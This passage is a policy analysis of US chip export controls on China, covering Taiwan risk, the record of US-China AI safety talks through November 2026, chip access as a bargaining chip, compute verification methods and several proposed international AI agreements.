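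All of these inputs are guesses, and the range is wide because there is little evidence to narrow them. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how much weight it gives to chips, and there has been no comparable war. The preventive effect accounts for most of the high total, and it depends on a belief that could change within months. Analysts broadly agree that politics matters more than chips, which favours the middle case over the high one, but most of them wrote before Chinese officials began to discuss an intelligence explosion.

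The table compares the entire system of controls with no controls. In the middle case, a single licence that changed China's dependence a tenth as much as the whole system does would change the yearly risk by less than 0.01 points. An official could reasonably ignore Taiwan when deciding on an ordinary licence. The risk would deserve much more weight in a decision to cut China off almost completely, especially if Chinese leaders had begun to describe the American lead as decisive.

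## How China reads the controls and what that does to AI safety talks

Critics predict that the controls will make Beijing refuse to discuss AI safety, or treat every American proposal as a trap. The two governments have discussed AI several times since 2024, always with controls in force, so the prediction can be checked against those talks.

### Containment and self-reliance

Chinese officials describe the controls as containment. In March 2023, five months after the first chip rule, Xi Jinping told political delegates that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China. In an April 2024 phone call, he told President Biden that American technology restrictions created risks instead of reducing them, and that China would not sit back and watch.

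Chinese officials object to American AI partnerships in similar terms. On 16 November 2026, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an AI supply chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. According to China News Service, she replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity, and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles.

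Besides the charge that Washington intends to contain China, a common Chinese claim is that the controls have helped China's own industry. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in March 2025 that blockades lead to breakthroughs and suppression leads to innovation.

Chinese companies that sell chips have more reason to welcome this effect than those that need them. Huawei's Eric Xu has called for complete self-sufficiency, and his company gains customers when Nvidia can't sell in China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips, never money, had been his company's problem. Alibaba dropped a plan to spin off its cloud business in November 2023 and blamed the American rules.

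Beijing's behaviour fits the second claim fairly well. It discouraged companies from buying the H20 and held up the H200, which a government desperate for foreign chips would be unlikely to do. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who saw a "paucity of orders" for the H200 while China builds its own chips. He added that China was probably many years behind. This is an American official's interpretation, though, and Chinese labs were renting Nvidia chips abroad at the same time.

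If the Chinese government resents the controls as containment, it may reject limits on AI as further containment. If it thinks the controls have helped Chinese chipmakers, it has less to resent, but also less to gain from having them lifted. Chinese officials have a reason to claim that the controls backfire even if they don't believe it, because the American government would have little reason to keep the controls if it agreed.

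### Beijing's answer to Amodei

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei called for an AI slowdown that would eventually include China, and for tighter chip controls in the meantime. Chinese officials and commentators responded mostly to the second request. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The ministry treated an executive's personal essay as American policy, although President Trump had rejected a slowdown the day before.

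An editorial in the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". According to Laurie Chen of Reuters, the editorial accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global AI governance. It also argued that excluding China from innovation would mean more trial and error worldwide and a greater risk of losing control of AI. This argument has some merit, since labs that don't share what they learn from accidents may repeat them. But chip controls don't prevent Chinese labs from reading published safety research or publishing their own tests, which few of them did before 2026.

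Three researchers also spoke to the paper. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, said Amodei accepts that pacing will need China's cooperation but openly seeks to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI for robots and other machines at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people say its technology will decide national security and the future of civilisation.

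Xiang's objection is the hardest to answer, because the chip controls make the offer of cooperation look insincere to a Chinese official. But none of the three spoke in a neutral setting, and a state tabloid is unlikely to have quoted a researcher who praised the plan.

Despite the public anger, the two governments went ahead with their previously planned talks about a week later. The talks were their first AI dialogue of the Trump presidency, and the commerce ministry, which had condemned the essay, announced them.

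### The record of official talks

| Meeting | State of the controls | Agreed on AI | Refused or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | October 2023 rule in force | Nothing beyond an exchange of views | No joint statement; Washington would not negotiate over the controls |
| Lima, November 2024 | The same, with a large expansion two weeks away | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | No way to check compliance |
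| Beijing, May 2026 | H200 sales possible case by case | Better communication on AI risks, in a summary that also covers September | No announced limits on AI |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | H200 sales still possible, rented chips largely available | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | No announced relief from the controls and no limits on AI |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | New rule on rented chips, released three days earlier | Humans should take part in military decisions, by the American account | No written text on military AI; the new rule stayed |

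Biden and Xi agreed to hold the Geneva talks when they met in California in November 2023, a month after Washington tightened the controls. Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic, co-led the American delegation. American officials said beforehand that their technology policies were not negotiable. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation protested the restrictions and the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI. The two sides published separate accounts, and no second round followed under Biden.

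The Geneva meeting is the critics' best evidence, because the dispute over chips took up part of a meeting about safety. But six months later in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, even though the US had not relaxed the controls since Geneva.

Washington added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools to the controls on 2 December 2024. The next day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It did not withdraw from the nuclear statement, but keeping it required little of China.

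By the Beijing summit in May 2026, the controls on direct sales were looser than they had been under Biden. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* credits the May and September summits together with improving communication on AI risks. The leaders also set up a joint Board of Trade after the May meeting. It is less clear what they agreed on AI in May, and the two specific steps date from September.

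China's commerce ministry said the "first dialogue" on AI took place during the September trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The US administration, however, treated the session planned for November as the first. Chinese state television, relayed by the financial news site Wallstreetcn, reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the two sides at the September talks in New York.

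A few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to hold another round of talks in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the visit also produced a $30 billion reciprocal tariff reduction. The governments extended their trade truce by two months. Beijing declined to adopt Trump's term "super intelligence", saying only that it respected the American wording.

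Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* lists Bessent's possible topics: autonomous AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. On 10 November, Bessent said the next session would cover sharing testing methods as well as the incident channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

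### Shenzhen and the weeks after it

The November rule comes closest to a direct test because it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. On 17 November, China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and said the rule went against what the two leaders had agreed. In the same statement, it asked Washington to return to consultation and threatened countermeasures only "if the US persists", The Straits Times reported.

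Xi still told Trump at the meeting that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) notes that neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned chips. Both leaders seem to have kept the chip dispute out of the public part of the meeting, though they may have argued about it in private.

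Bessent announced the most specific result the next day on American television. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control in general terms but no limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation, a question neither government has answered.

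Beijing then chose to wait. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports, although it could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said China was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted, and that China's response would depend on how much its companies were harmed. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, which quotes him, adds that Xi wants stable relations before a Party congress in 2027.

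Other talks also continued, with officials discussing farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

US lawmakers plan to add chip provisions to the annual defence bill in December, according to UA.News' *China to engage both parties in the US Congress*, which cites the South China Morning Post. The proposals would track licensed chips and close the gaps that let Chinese companies use restricted chips through cloud services. Trump and Xi are due to meet again that month at the Group of 20 summit in Florida.

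### Why the record cannot settle the argument

The record is strong evidence against the claim that the controls stop the two governments from talking, but much weaker evidence on whether they make the talks less substantive. A small calculation shows the difference. It starts with an illustrative 50% confidence in each claim and compares each with the view that the controls have no effect on the talks.

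| Claim | What happened | Chance of that if the claim is true | Chance if the controls have no effect | Confidence in the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls stop leaders from discussing AI | They discussed it three days after a new rule | 10% | 80% | 11% |
| Controls make agreements vaguer | The agreement was vague | 80% | 70% | 53% |

Two rivals would be expected to reach vague agreements with or without chip controls. To measure how the controls affected the substance of the agreements, an analyst would need to know what Washington and Beijing would have agreed to without the controls.

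Other disagreements could also explain why the talks have produced little. Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation" of superintelligence, while Beijing wants a central role for the United Nations, so they would disagree about binding rules even without the chip controls. But the AI incidents of 2026 gave both governments a new reason to talk, unrelated to export policy.

In 2025 China also used its control of rare earths, metals needed for magnets and many electronics, to put pressure on American industry. Since then, both governments have had a lot to lose if the trade truce collapsed. Trump has also made personal diplomacy with Xi central to his China policy, with four meetings planned for 2026. If the president had cared less about these meetings, Beijing might have cancelled one over the November rule.

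The talks may also affect the controls. Washington issued no major new chip rule in the months before Xi's state visit, and Trump defended Commerce's slow approach as a way to avoid a quarrel with China. If American officials hold back new rules when relations matter most, summits will tend to follow periods of restraint, and the controls will look less harmful to diplomacy than they are. The Shenzhen meeting is the most informative case on the list because it doesn't fit that pattern.

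But when the leaders met in Shenzhen, Beijing was reacting only to an announcement. Chinese companies had hardly lost any chips, because existing data centres have until 17 February to get licences. Zhou said that the effect on Chinese companies would decide China's response. If the bureau refuses most applications and Beijing still sends senior officials to the AI dialogue in the spring, that would be much better evidence that the talks can survive the controls than one cordial meeting in November.

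Bessent gave his agenda six days before the rule came out, so it offers another way to test the claim that controls leave the talks without substance. If the Chinese side later refuses to share testing methods or sends only diplomats to a session meant for technical staff, the rule is a likely cause, though not the only possible one. If testing stays on the agenda, that claim would lose some support.

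### Whether to discuss chips separately

Sun Chenghao, who studies US-China relations at Tsinghua University, advises the two governments to discuss chips and AI safety in separate meetings. This is appealing because neither side could settle the chip dispute at the Geneva meeting. Officials can agree on how to report a runaway AI agent without first agreeing on who may buy an H200 chip.

The two governments have instead put the AI dialogue inside their trade negotiations, under Bessent and He, who also bargain over tariffs. Bessent also pressed for the November rule and is one of the people most responsible for cutting off Chinese access to rented chips. Even if the governments separated the agendas, Bessent would still be the person He meets to discuss AI safety.

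The present arrangement has advantages. A vice-premier and a treasury secretary can promise more than the delegations that went to Geneva. Officials who handle both subjects could also exchange a concession on one for a concession on the other, which Sun's arrangement would make harder.

Separate meetings would not be safe from retaliation either. China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, although the talks did not cover those sales. In August 2022 it cancelled climate talks and several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. However, there is no well-known case of China cancelling an AI meeting over chips.

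Narrow technical groups may be more durable. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that American and Chinese military officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. The new chip rule took effect on the second day of the meeting. A similar group on AI incidents, with fixed dates and engineers attending, would follow Sun's advice without removing AI from the leaders' agenda. It would still need political support. The two militaries' memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly because American officials disagree among themselves.

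### Exchanges among scientists

Scientists produced a more detailed agreement than the diplomats did under the same controls. In March 2024, two months before Geneva, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The participants included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They proposed red lines that no AI system should cross:

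- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval
- seeking power
- helping people make weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own
- deceiving its designers or regulators

The controls were practically the same at both meetings, so they can't explain why the scientists agreed on a text and the officials did not. A likelier reason is that the scientists' text wasn't binding, so they did not have to say who would inspect a lab or what would happen to a country that cheated, which are questions governments struggle to agree on.

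Scientists also have less reason than officials to use a meeting to protest against export policy, and their governments gain less by cancelling it. But scientists are more exposed to other measures. In March 2025 Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped to host the Beijing dialogue, on its trade blacklist. The listing restricts what American companies may supply to the academy without a licence. It doesn't forbid anyone to talk to the academy's researchers, but a cautious university lawyer might advise against it. Beijing's reported advice to AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States also discourages contact. Anyone who wants scientific exchange to survive should worry at least as much about blacklists, visas and travel advice as about chip thresholds.

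Officials could use the scientists' work when they next meet. Gilad Abiri, who wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Researchers from both countries could draft the tests and try them on open-weight models without either side sharing secrets. The governments would then only have to decide whether to make the tests compulsory.

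Comparing the two kinds of meeting would also help identify what the controls do. If Chinese scientists keep working with Americans on testing after February but Chinese officials withdraw from it, the likely obstacle is official resentment of American policy. If both withdraw, travel limits and Beijing's pressure on its researchers would be at least as plausible an explanation.

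## Using chip access as a bargaining chip in an AI agreement

The two governments have so far exchanged promises that require little of either. Limits that slowed China's own labs would be a much bigger concession, and Beijing would probably want something in return. Washington's most obvious offer is relief from the chip controls. Negotiators would have to decide what each side gives, how each checks the other, and what happens if one of them cheats.

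### What Washington could offer

| Offer | What China would get | How fast Washington could take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Licences to buy H200s or better chips | Compute inside China | It could stop new shipments but not recover delivered chips |
| Licences for remote access | Compute in data centres abroad | Within days, if the operators obey |
| Permission to service chipmaking machines | More and better Chinese chips | Over months or years, as the machines wear out |
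| A promise of no new controls | Time to plan | Immediately, by issuing a new rule |

Servicing does the most damage to later bargaining, because it helps China make chips that Washington can't withhold. Remote access does the least.

Beijing may care most about a US promise not to add new export controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". In The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), Paul Triolo said Chinese officials see any new control as a violation of the truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025.

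Congress may soon limit what a president can offer China. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that leaders of both houses had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, so a president could not offer them until mid-2028. Another originally barred foreign companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but now would require them to ask for US permission, which negotiators could offer to grant.

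### What it could ask for in return

Incident reports are the easiest request. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for them, though EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither has said who will staff it or what follows an alert. Washington has little reason to trade chips for these reports, because both countries benefit from them and Beijing agreed to the channel without any announced easing of chip controls. Washington's quiet cooperation with Moscow on permissive action links, coded locks that stop a thief from using a nuclear weapon, is a precedent. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who once worked on arms control with Russia, described it in his podcast debate with Mallaby, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* (2026).

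Safety evaluations cost little to run, but sharing the results could reveal how good a country's models are at cyberattacks. Bessent has said he expects the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing models before release, ChinaTechNews reports. A stronger agreement would make the tests compulsory and let each government see the other's results.

Washington could also ask Chinese labs to protect their model weights. Belfield uses a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, on which level three should stop criminal gangs and level five is meant to withstand attacks by states. In 2024 no company met level three. Protecting weights means not publishing them, so this request would also restrict open-weight models. Mallaby wants the United States and China to agree not to publish the most powerful weights, and then to supply AI to other countries on the same condition.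 McGuire accepts that such models are dangerous but would hold back Chinese labs first, because they make the best ones.

A limit on training compute would hurt China the most, since it could stop a lab from building its next model. Access to more chips could still make up for such a limit, because most chips are used to run models for users rather than to train them. A Chinese company could earn more from the extra compute while keeping its training runs under the limit. The deal would depend on inspectors being able to tell the two uses apart.

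### When a range of acceptable deals exists

Let x be the amount of chip relief, in units of, say, 100,000 chips. A deal is possible if some value of x satisfies

c / v ≤ x ≤ p × B / h

where

- c is what the limits cost China, and v is what each unit of relief is worth to it
- B is what the limits are worth to the United States if China keeps them, and p is the chance that it does
- h is the harm that each unit of relief does to the United States.

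The left side is the least China will accept, and the right side is the most the United States will offer. The table starts from the invented values c = 30, v = 10, B = 40, p = 90% and h = 6, and changes them one case at a time.

| Case | Least relief China accepts | Most relief the US offers | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| Weak verification (p = 40%) | 3 | 2.7 | No |
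| Better Chinese chips (v = 4) | 7.5 | 6 | No |
| China can use the chips only to serve users (h = 4) | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| Both countries accept the limits (c = 10, B = 30) | 1 | 4.5 | Yes |

In the last case, the United States also slows down, so China gives up less and the United States gains less.

Once Chinese chips have improved that much, even perfect verification would not make a deal possible, because the United States would still offer at most 6.7 units, too few for China to accept. A deal would be possible if both countries accepted limits, since China would then accept as few as 2.5 units and the United States would offer up to 4.5. As chips become a weaker incentive for China, the United States could offer to limit itself instead.

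### Which checks are ready in 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI chips. The methods a treaty needs most are the least mature.

| Method | Readiness in April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records from cloud companies | Ready | Misses chips that a lab owns itself |
| Software that recognises training from power, memory and network use | Ready if the operator cooperates | Nobody has tested it properly against disguised training |
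| Power meters and heat sensing | Ready for finding large sites | Can't tell AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Needs some engineering | A customer can split its work among several providers |
| Counters on the chip that record its total computation | Needs research | No working prototype |

Two other methods, cryptographic proof of what a lab trained and limits built into the chip, are also among the least mature. On-chip counters would need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread. If the work had started in April, they would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers built those counters for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them.

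The recognition software was 95% accurate in tests on ten kinds of model. Suppose inspectors apply it to 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are secret training runs, and it correctly classifies 95% of the secret runs and 95% of the other jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the secret runs, but also about 50 innocent jobs. Inspectors would need a way to investigate about 60 flagged jobs, and the company would have to let them. Ansari thinks a treaty needs hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than tamper-proof hardware.

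Location checks are closer to use. A server sends a chip a signal, and the chip answers with a code that only it can produce. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A round trip to Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can't make the reply arrive sooner unless someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from somewhere closer to the server.

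The chip industry has disagreed about whether tracking chips is practical. Its American trade association called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible" in March, but Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported in 2025 that Google already tracks its own chips. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting AI chips to install its tracking software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

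TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers just over 100,000 chips, a tiny share of the world's stock. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the software can cryptographically verify that a chip is genuine only if it is from the Blackwell or Vera Rubin generation. This excludes the H200, the best chip that Washington licenses for China, which belongs to the older Hopper generation.

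The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills, would require tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could accept inspections, company statements or location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill requires "periodic" inspections, not random ones, so a cheat could move chips before inspectors arrived. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the bill does not specify what happens if a user fakes the signals.

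Location tracking is better for detecting smuggling than for checking compliance with a treaty, because it shows where a chip is but not who uses it or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes this objection, using the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company or a firm linked to China. If China bought chips legally and declared where it kept them, tracking could at least show that nobody had moved them to a secret site.

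The verification methods that are ready now work best on rented chips, where the cloud company already records what its customers use. ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips made up about 37% of China's compute. To check the rest, Washington would have to rely on spies, satellites or inspectors inside China. If the limits applied to both countries, China would have to check up to six times as much compute in the United States and elsewhere, and American companies would have to admit Chinese inspectors.

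### What follows a breach

If China broke a deal after a year, its gain would depend on how it had obtained the chips. If it had bought 100,000 chips with a working life of four years, it would have 300,000 chip-years of computing left. If it had rented them, it would have none once the operator cut off access. If it had bought chips that report their location, it would still have 300,000, although the US government would learn sooner if someone moved them.

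In their debate, McGuire told Mallaby that Washington could cut off Chinese labs that rented American cloud services, whereas a halt in chip exports would take a few years to work. Mallaby asked how anyone could cut off the labs without knowing which accounts were Chinese. The November rule partly addresses this problem by giving operators a reason to identify their customers.

If a chip stopped working unless its maker renewed a licence, China could own it while the United States could still turn it off. But nobody has built such a chip that is ready for use in an agreement. Chinese regulators, who were already questioning Nvidia about security flaws in the H20, would be unlikely to accept a chip with a deliberate off switch.

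The timing of the relief also affects whether China complies. China is better off cheating when the gain exceeds the chance of getting caught multiplied by the value of the relief still to come. Suppose Washington promises four yearly deliveries of chips, each worth 10 to China. If cheating is worth 15 and inspectors would catch it 60% of the time, China needs at least 25 still to come to stay honest. It has 30 left after the first delivery but only 20 after the second, when it becomes better off cheating. A rental agreement with no end date would always leave China some future access to lose.

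China would also need a way to respond to an American breach, and it has one in gallium. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to US government figures in The Straits Times, and has suspended its ban on exports to the United States rather than lifting it. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University called this a "re-escalation switch" that Beijing could use if Washington's next chip rule went further. American policy on the H20 and H200 changed three times in 2025, so Beijing would be sensible to keep that option whatever Washington promised.

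### The argument that sales preserve dependence

Jensen Huang of Nvidia and David Sacks, Trump's adviser, think Washington gets more leverage from selling chips than from withholding them. Their case has six steps:

1. Most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. To move to Huawei's chips, they have to rewrite and retest much of it.
2. About half the world's AI researchers are Chinese, by Huang's estimate. If they can buy Nvidia's chips, they will keep building on its platform, and so will foreigners who use their models.
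3. Every chip they buy from Nvidia is one that Huawei doesn't sell. Huawei loses revenue and the customers who would help it find faults.
4. A ban gives Huawei a protected home market, and it can later use the scale it gains there to compete abroad.
5. The United States can sell older chips and keep the best for itself, while Nvidia spends the profits on research.
6. China then depends on a supply that Washington could cut off in a crisis.

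Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim of selling chips to China was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese regulators soon began discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip.

That reaction points to the weakest part of the argument, which is that it only works if China agrees to become dependent. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, writes that Beijing doesn't want American chips because Washington could exploit the weakness at any time, so it accepts worse chips for a while to avoid permanent dependence. MacCarthy concludes that the controls only speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. But if Beijing is determined to become self-sufficient anyway, relaxing the controls won't make it dependent. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting American chips because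 it wanted independence in semiconductors.

The third step also fails while Huawei can sell every chip it makes. If China bought a million H200s and Huawei lost sales equivalent to 200,000 of them, Chinese labs would still gain the equivalent of 800,000. The step will become more plausible if Chinese factories begin to produce a surplus, because Nvidia would then take customers from Huawei. McGuire adds that American companies are also short of chips, so each chip sold to China could have gone to an American company.

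The argument is strongest on software. Chinese labs still prefer Nvidia's chips for training, and while they use CUDA they aren't improving Huawei's alternative. The research firm TrendForce projects that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, according to The Korea Times. Huang could blame the controls for that fall, while his critics could blame Beijing's policy of buying Chinese. Both have contributed, but the figures don't show how much each did.

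Nvidia has a financial interest in selling chips to China. Eastland reports that it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China and the surrounding region in the three months to October. Huang resigned in November over a scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy, then returned after 11 days. Senators of both parties questioned him about smuggled chips on 3 December (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The scandal is a reason to check Nvidia's claims about who buys its products, but, as MacCarthy says, it does not refute the case for selling them.

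### Whether either government wants the trade

Beijing has let only a few companies buy the H200 and capped how many they can have, The Korea Times reports. Nvidia took a $400 million charge for unsold stock. Kyle Chan of Brookings attributes China's calm about the controls to its growing confidence in its own chips. But Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security calls the controls "the key obstacle to China's AI progress" in the Los Angeles Times article *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

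Beijing may refuse H200 sales in China while quietly valuing access to chips abroad. An H200 sold in China competes with Huawei for a customer, while a chip that Alibaba rents in Malaysia adds compute without taking a sale from Huawei at home. Beijing also has good reason to seem uninterested in chips that it may later have to make concessions to get.

The US government says its chip export controls are not open to negotiation. In September 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the United States had taken all export controls that are national security issues "off the table". Greer, who attended that month's AI talks in New York, said neither side raised them there. By contrast, former Biden administration officials cited in The Korea Times said Chinese officials at the 2024 talks in Geneva tied progress on AI safety to relief from the controls.

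Greer was describing trade talks, where giving up a security measure for soybean sales or tariffs would be hard to defend. Trading chip access for verified limits on dangerous AI would exchange one security measure for another, so the usual objection to mixing trade and security would not apply. The H20 ban was also a national security measure in April 2025, and Washington was bargaining with it by July. Greer's position is a real obstacle to a deal in the next few months, but it is weak evidence of what Washington would do after a serious AI accident.

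### Three proposals for an agreement

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes that member countries regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and coordinate export controls on chips and cloud computing. It is modeled on Atoms for Peace, under which the United States and its allies supplied nuclear technology for civilian use. In that program, a buyer's promise of peaceful use was weak protection once it had the hardware. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor from Canada that used American heavy water.

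The Secure Chips Agreement and the international AI agency behind it are two of four institutions that Belfield proposes, with access to chips as the reward for joining each. The third is a set of national rules that would first require developers to report large training runs, and later to assess the risks and get approval before starting. The fourth is a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs.

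He expects this to take years or decades, and puts agreements with adversaries in the last phase of the joint project. His plan assumes that frontier training will keep needing huge sites. By 2030 the largest training run could use 5 gigawatts, as much as the biggest nuclear power plants produce, and a site drawing that much power would be hard to hide. He accepts that the plan would lose much of its appeal if better algorithms or training across scattered sites removed the need for huge ones.

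The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) starts with the United States and China instead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that could last for decades. They set their limits by the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
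|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban |

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, used about four times as much computing power as the ban would allow. People could keep using existing models, but the agreement would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide.

Members would find existing chips through sales records, power use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and would track new chips from the factory onward. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. Running at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The November rule lets a data centre rent about 758 H100s to Chinese companies without a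 licence, enough to reach 10²⁴ in 15 days at that speed. A threshold that slows China in a race is therefore much too loose to enforce a halt.

Both countries would stop under this draft, so Washington would not be trading chips for Chinese restraint. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets and that the political will does not exist. They argue that a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the agreement despite these drawbacks. Their plan depends most on inspectors because on-chip monitoring, which would reduce the need for visits, is still years away.

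### Whether a lead or restraint has to come first

McGuire thinks the United States should build the largest possible lead and negotiate from there. When he worked in the Biden White House, he and his colleagues doubted that China would bargain in good faith, because it saw arms control as a trick that had helped the United States defeat the Soviet Union. Mallaby thinks Washington could have offered China a partnership in 2022 to keep AI from terrorists and rogue states, and that the chip controls closed off that possibility. He found the academics and lab heads he met in China more concerned about controlling AI than Washington assumes. McGuire replies that China can join such an agreement while still competing, and doesn't need American chips as a reward for protecting itself.

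The 2025 trade war offers some evidence on whether chip access works as a bargaining chip. In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of several rare earths, and Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. After talks in London in June, China allowed more rare earth exports and Washington allowed H20 sales again, a step Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked to the supply of magnets. Each side imposed new restrictions that autumn, then agreed in Busan to suspend them. China had strong leverage of its own, so the episode does not show that a large American lead makes Beijing negotiate.

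The deal is also a poor model for an AI agreement. Each government could see whether the other's shipments arrived, and could stop its own within days if they did not. A secret training run would be harder to detect and to respond to quickly. Beijing's later refusal to buy many H20s also makes it doubtful that it made the deal to get chips. Tariffs, and the controls on chip design software that Washington lifted that July, probably mattered more.

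The American and Soviet missile race is better evidence on the order of events. The United States led by ten to one in 1961, and while it was still ahead, the two countries agreed in 1963 to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. But Moscow did not accept a limit on the number of its missiles until 1972, when it had about 1,600 launchers and the United States had 1,054.

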